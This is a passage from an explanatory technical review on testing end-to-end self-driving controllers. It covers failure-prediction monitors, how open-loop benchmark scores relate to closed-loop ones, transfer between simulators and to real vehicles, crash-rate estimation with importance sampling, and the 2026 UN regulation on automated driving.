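In a single scene, the same researchers replaced the models' explanations with contradictory ones, and Alpamayo-1.5's path didn't change at all. Manalu and colleagues found a clear average effect for this model across 349 driving events. The larger study is better evidence of how the model usually behaves, but there can be an average effect even if some scenes show none. A tester who wants to rely on an explanation for a particular crash should therefore edit the explanation in that scene and check whether the path changes.

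*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies how to check during a drive whether the path matches the text. This is difficult because the text usually refers to the scene, while the path is a list of coordinates. To check "yield to the cyclist", for example, a program has to find the cyclist and work out which paths count as yielding. A mismatch makes a moment worth examining more closely, but a match doesn't prove that the text gives the real reason for the path.

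### Predicting a failure during the drive

Some monitors try to detect when a controller is about to fail, without explaining why. In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a small linear model on the internal values that three driving networks use to represent other road users, the car's own motion and the road. The model estimates the risk that, within the next two seconds, the car will collide, commit a red-light or stop-sign offence, or leave its route. The driving networks stayed unchanged, and calculating the risk added less than 3% to their computing time.

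They tested the monitor on 44 Bench2Drive routes that weren't in its training data. For the last two columns, they set the alarm threshold on the same routes so that at most 5% of safe frames triggered an alarm. Missed failures count as zero seconds of warning.

| Controller | AUROC | Failures with a warning | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 | 50% | 0.70 s |
| UniAD | 0.868 | 73% | 1.12 s |
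| VAD | 0.853 | 71% | 1.23 s |

The share of failures with a warning is less informative than it looks, because a single alarm at any of the 40 simulator steps in the two seconds counts as a warning. An alarm that went off at random in 5% of steps would go off at least once in 87% of these two-second windows, which is more than the monitor achieved for any controller. AUROC is better evidence, because a random alarm can't score above 0.5 on average. For every controller, the monitor had a higher AUROC than the three existing methods it was compared with.

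With a threshold fixed in advance, a simpler method did better than the new monitor on DriveTransformer. The simpler method, which looks for sudden changes in the planned path and the controls, warned before 60% of failures, compared with 44% for the new monitor, and had slightly fewer false alarms.

Even a 5% false alarm rate would be a problem on the road. At 20 frames per second, the monitor would raise an average of one false alarm per second of safe driving. If the car braked each time, it could cause rear-end collisions.

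The monitor relies mostly on the numbers that represent the car's own motion. When Liang and colleagues removed these from the DriveTransformer monitor on a new set of routes, the share of failures with a warning fell from 68% to 41%. Removing the road information made almost no difference to how well the monitor ranked the frames by risk. The researchers warn against treating such scores as causal explanations, so these results don't establish that most failures begin in the planning of the car's motion. A car about to crash may be moving unusually whether it missed a pedestrian or chose a bad path. For diagnosis, the risk score is most useful for timing. If it starts to rise 1.5 seconds before the crash, the tester can begin the replay shortly before the rise.

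## What simulated results say about other tests and real roads

A tester who has found and explained InterFuser's failures in CARLA still doesn't know whether it would fail in the same situations in another simulator or on a real road, or how often it would encounter those situations there.

### Predicting closed-loop scores from open-loop ones

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues used published results for 15 controllers to check whether cheap open-loop tests predict the results of closed-loop ones.

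The traditional open-loop measure, L2 error, is the distance between the planned path and the path the recorded driver took. The researchers compared it with closed-loop driving scores for seven controllers using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. A good error measure should come close to −1, because smaller errors should go with higher scores. The paper reports −0.36, but the values in its table give −0.14. With only seven controllers, neither figure differs reliably from zero. The weak negative correlation also depends on TCP, which has both the largest error and the lowest score. Without TCP, the correlation is +0.37, so controllers with larger errors tended to score higher.

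NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, judges where a plan would lead. The controller receives one recorded moment and plans four seconds ahead. A program then moves the car along this plan while all other road users repeat their recorded movements, and it calculates the PDM score:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

NC stands for avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault, and DAC for staying on the drivable part of the road. A serious violation of either sets the whole score to zero. The other terms rate time to collision, comfort (C) and progress (EP). Eight controllers had complete results on both benchmarks:

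| Controller | PDM score | Avoiding collisions (NC) | Progress (EP) | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
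| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

Across the eight controllers, the rank correlation between NAVSIM's PDM score and Bench2Drive's driving score is 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. Much of the agreement comes from the weakest three controllers, which finish last in the same order on both benchmarks. Among the other five, the correlation is only 0.6. SafeDrive drops from third place on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive, and DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2 swap the first two places. NAVSIM can therefore help a developer discard a weak controller, but it is a poor guide to which of two good ones drives better. Part of the disagreement may be chance, since Wang and colleagues put the variation between Bench2Drive runs of the same controller at about five points.

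Progress alone predicts the driving score fairly well, with a correlation of 0.83. The correlation for collision avoidance is only 0.45, but all eight controllers score between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, too close together to separate them much. The lower correlation therefore doesn't mean that avoiding collisions matters less.

SafeDrive has the best collision score but ranks fifth in closed loop. The researchers' most plausible explanation is that NAVSIM's traffic doesn't react, so a plan that keeps well away from everyone gets a good score. In a closed loop, a car that never pulls into a gap may wait until its time runs out.

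The comparison mixes controllers with different networks, sensors and training data. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research that found a steadier relationship within one family of networks, where closed-loop failures fell along a predictable curve as open-loop error fell. The relationship did not hold between families. Open-loop tests are therefore more reliable for comparing two sizes of a team's own network than for comparing that network with a competitor's.

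### The same controller in several simulators

Each simulator has its own graphics, sensor models and vehicle physics. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeated tests of a driver-assistance system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and used three scores to measure how close each test came to a failure. One score was consistent between the simulators, another was consistent apart from a few outliers, and the third often differed. The researchers suspect that scores are less consistent when they depend on components that each simulator models differently, such as sensors. If so, the distance between two cars should transfer better than a score calculated from simulated sensor readings.

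A network trained on one simulator's images may also drive badly in another just because the road looks different. InterFuser learned from CARLA's images, so a crash in another simulator could come from unfamiliar graphics rather than the traffic situation. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) reduced this problem by training and fine-tuning a lane-keeping network until it could drive most of the training roads in every simulator. The study then used two general-purpose simulators together to predict failures in a third, which imitates a small physical car. The final comparison was still with a simulation, and the roads had no other traffic.

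*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* also compares the same driving networks across simulators. In one example, the car failed in one simulator because it stayed in the left lane as it entered the next stretch of road, but it kept to its lane on the same road in the other simulators. The researchers trained a classifier to predict such disagreements, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89. A tester could use it to decide which failures to check first in a second simulator.

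Agreement between simulators makes a failure more credible but doesn't prove that the failure is real, because two simulators can share a fault, such as giving wet roads too much grip. A tester also shouldn't discard a failure that appears in only one simulator, because that simulator may be the most realistic.

### From a simulator to a physical car

Few researchers have tested an end-to-end controller both in CARLA and on a full-size car. In their survey of post-training, Yang and colleagues list limited evaluation on real vehicles among the field's main difficulties. *DriveE2E* (2025), which rebuilt real intersections as closed-loop tests, gives practical reasons for not testing on roads. Real traffic never repeats exactly, so two controllers can't face the same situation, and directing the traffic could endanger other people. The network must also run in real time on the car's computer,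 with sensors and controls that differ from those in the simulator.

Real-world tests are much less dangerous with small vehicles. In *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* (2026), researchers trained a network for 200,000 steps in a simulated laboratory corridor, then used it to drive a small electric vehicle without further training. Using only its camera, the vehicle steered around the obstacle in every real trial, but its sideways position varied more than in the simulator as it drove on towards its goal. A wide corridor leaves room for that extra variation, but on a road with 80 cm of space on each side, it could make a car cross the line.

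*A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) pairs a miniature car on a printed track with a simulated copy. A larger network trained on real drives and on simulated images altered to look real completed all four routes on the track. A network trained only on real data completed fewer, as did a smaller network. This is evidence that simulated images can help in training, but not that the simulated copy predicts where the real car fails. Testing that would require comparing failures route by route.

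*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) reports that a controller that performs well in simulation can still fail when researchers install it directly in a full-size car. After the researchers adapted the controller's inputs and outputs to the vehicle, it could drive without training on real roads.

A poor result is hard to interpret when a controller moves from simulation to a real car. If InterFuser stops for a pedestrian in CARLA but not on a test track, the real camera may have a different field of view, the brakes may respond later, or the network may not recognise a real person. A tester could check recognition by running the network offline on images recorded at the track. To check the brakes, the tester could send the same brake command to the simulated and real cars and compare how far each one rolls.

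### Streets rebuilt from recordings

3D artists made CARLA's streets. A newer kind of simulator builds its streets from recorded drives, so its images look much more like real camera images. *HUGSIM* (2024) does this with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a very large number of small, soft-edged coloured blobs. A program adjusts the blobs until pictures rendered from the recorded camera positions match the original images. The simulator can then render the blobs from wherever the controller has driven the car.

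HUGSIM runs closed-loop tests on more than 70 recorded sequences from four public datasets, with over 400 scenarios based on them.

The simulator's images are most reliable near the path the recording car drove. If that car stayed in the right lane and the controller moves 3 m to the left, the simulator has to show surfaces that no camera captured from that angle, or at all. It may render them blurred or distorted. Other vehicles present the same problem. A recording may show only the back of a car, but the simulator must also show its front if that car turns towards the ego vehicle. HUGSIM has methods for both problems, but they have to fill in what the recording lacks. Image errors are therefore most likely when the ego vehicle swerves or leaves its lane, which are the moments testers care about most.

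A simulator can produce realistic images and still have unrealistic traffic or physics. The blobs that make up the picture contain no information about how another driver would react to a cut-in or how far a car slides on a wet road. For InterFuser, the simulator would also have to generate lidar points.

HUGSIM's score has a separate weakness. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues point out that it follows NAVSIM in rating the path the controller predicts rather than the path the car drives. If the steering code follows a good plan badly and the car clips a parked van, the plan may still earn points. A tester who uses HUGSIM should also log actual collisions.

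### From failures to a crash rate

A search for dangerous situations can't give a crash rate for ordinary driving. Neither can a benchmark like Bench2Drive, which stages critical situations far more often than drivers normally meet them.

*TeraSim* (2025) defines the crash rate as crashes divided by distance driven, and notes that this is meaningful only if the simulated traffic statistically resembles real traffic. To get a rate from individual scenarios, a tester has to weight each one by how often it occurs on the road. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once per 10,000 km, and the controller crashes in 20% of tests of this situation. That implies one crash per 50,000 km from such cut-ins.

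For several situations, the tester multiplies each frequency by its crash probability and adds up the results. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Situation | How often it occurs | Tests ending in a crash | Crashes per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car cuts in at short distance | Once per 10,000 km | 20% | 20 |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a van | Once per 100,000 km | 60% | 6 |
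| The light turns yellow just before the junction | Once per 100 km | 0.1% | 10 |

The total is 36 crashes per million kilometres, or one per 28,000 km. A search program would rank the pedestrian highest, although that situation adds the fewest crashes. The yellow light looks almost harmless in testing but adds more crashes because it occurs a thousand times as often.

Such estimates are very uncertain. If the 20% comes from two crashes in ten runs, the true crash probability could be anything from about 3% to 56%, so the cut-ins could cause one crash per 400,000 km or one per 18,000 km. Common situations need even more runs. Even after ten clean runs at the yellow light, the crash probability could still be 26%, or 2,600 crashes per million kilometres. The frequencies are uncertain too. If a fleet has recorded four dangerous cut-ins in 40,000 km, the true rate could be anywhere from one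 per 4,000 km to one per 37,000 km.

The tests must also reflect how the situation usually unfolds. If a search selects cut-ins that leave 3 m of space, while most real ones leave 15 m, the 20% is far too high for cut-ins in general. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes three kinds of bias in generated scenarios: in how drivers behave, how vehicles move and how often different scenes appear. Its program, CrashSim, looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers.

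A sum over known situations also leaves out every danger that nobody has thought to test.

### Sampling rare crashes

Simulating ordinary traffic and counting crashes requires no list of situations, but it takes far too long. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash in any time step between one in a billion and one in a million. With crash probability p and N independent steps, the relative standard error of the estimated rate is about 1/√(Np). For p = 10⁻⁸, an error of 10% requires 10¹⁰ steps, or about 32 years of driving at ten steps per second.

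*Importance sampling* makes dangerous events more common in the test and corrects for this afterwards. If a drive x has probability P(x) in natural traffic and q(x) in the test, a crash in that drive counts as P(x)/q(x) of a crash.

Suppose each simulated drive is 1 km long, and a dangerous cut-in naturally occurs in one drive in 10,000. The test makes it occur in half the drives, so each crash after a cut-in counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a crash. If 1,000 drives contain 500 cut-ins and 100 crashes, all of them after a cut-in, the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00002 crashes per kilometre, or one per 50,000 km, as in the first example. Without importance sampling, the tester would need about 5.5 million drives for the same precision.

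The method gives the right answer on average only if every crash that can happen in natural traffic can also happen in the test. It also becomes unstable if the test changes the traffic's behaviour too much. The probability of a drive is the product of the probabilities of every action in it, so altering many vehicles at many moments multiplies many corrections together. A few drives can then have very large weights and dominate the result. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) therefore selects one vehicle that is well placed to challenge the car under test, makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely, and lets all the others drive naturally.

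In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a program to decide which manoeuvre to make more likely, and when. Ordinary reinforcement learning works badly for this because in nearly every time step no action could lead to a crash, so few steps are informative. The researchers removed the uncritical steps from the training data and joined up the critical ones. They then tested a real automated car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and reported that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic.

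The estimate also depends on the model of natural traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) explains that the model must match real data on both how drivers normally behave and how often safety-critical events occur. A model trained on ordinary driving can reproduce normal behavior but get the frequency of safety-critical events wrong, because its data contain so few crashes. The researchers therefore give simulated drivers small probabilities of making various human errors, chosen so that the simulated number of each crash type is as close as possible to the observed number.

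This calibration assumes that crashes rise in proportion to errors, so that twice as many distracted drivers cause twice as many distraction crashes. The researchers call this a necessary simplification. It is least accurate for crashes that require two errors. For example, if a crash happens only when one driver brakes late and the other fails to swerve, doubling the frequency of each error would quadruple the number of such crashes.

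Even a perfect traffic model doesn't correct for differences between simulated and real images. If InterFuser overlooks 1% of CARLA's pedestrians but 5% of real ones, the estimated number of crashes caused by overlooked pedestrians will be about five times too low. TeraSim builds on the traffic-flow simulator SUMO, so a tester would also have to connect it to a simulator that renders camera images and lidar points.

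### What regulators ask of simulation

In June 2026, a United Nations forum in Geneva approved the first global technical regulation for automated driving systems. China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed it jointly, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The forum is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but its members come from all over the world.

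The global technical regulation doesn't automatically become national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says each signatory is expected to begin adopting all or part of it, or to explain in writing why it can't. A parallel UN Regulation covers vehicle approval. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. The rules will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

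The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes rules that require manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-road tests. Manufacturers must also run a safety management system, submit a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe) and monitor the vehicles after release. According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods with pass and fail criteria. A high benchmark score would therefore not be enough for approval.

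Simulated results count as evidence only if the manufacturer can show that the simulator is trustworthy. UN News (2026) reports that virtual test tools must meet "strict credibility criteria". Elliot London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* describes the draft in more detail, from the viewpoint of rFpro, a company that sells simulators. Manufacturers must state what their simulation covers, its assumptions and limits, and the size of its numerical errors, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The draft sets no fixed level of realism, but calls for more realism where the risk is greater.

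A tester of InterFuser could start with braking. Suppose the car stops from 5 m/s within 2.3 m in CARLA but needs 3.1 m on a track. The tester would have to find the reason, perhaps a delay in the real brakes, correct the simulation and repeat the comparison at other speeds. The tester could then run thousands of variations in CARLA within the range of speeds checked. Track tests would cover a sample of the dangerous cases, and road tests would show whether the car meets situations that the scenarios left out.

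Some details of how authorities should check this evidence were still under discussion in 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists a European Commission proposal from April that would let authorities run their own confirmatory tests virtually, provided the tests stay within what the simulation can handle. It also lists a proposal from the engineering association SAE that would let assessors ask for scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and for variations of those already tested. Such variations would make it harder for a manufacturer to tune a system to a known list of tests. The accompanying guidance document could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

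The European Union already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles, including criteria for judging virtual test results, according to a recital on EUR-Lex. The Commission amended these rules in March 2026. China is preparing a mandatory standard with more detailed requirements than the global regulation. 王 (2026) reports in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* that the draft is complete, awaits approval and includes standardised test scenarios.

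Monitoring cars after release can reveal crashes that the simulation did not predict. If manufacturers also record how often their cars meet each kind of dangerous situation, testers could use these frequencies to estimate the crash rate more accurately from simulated failures.
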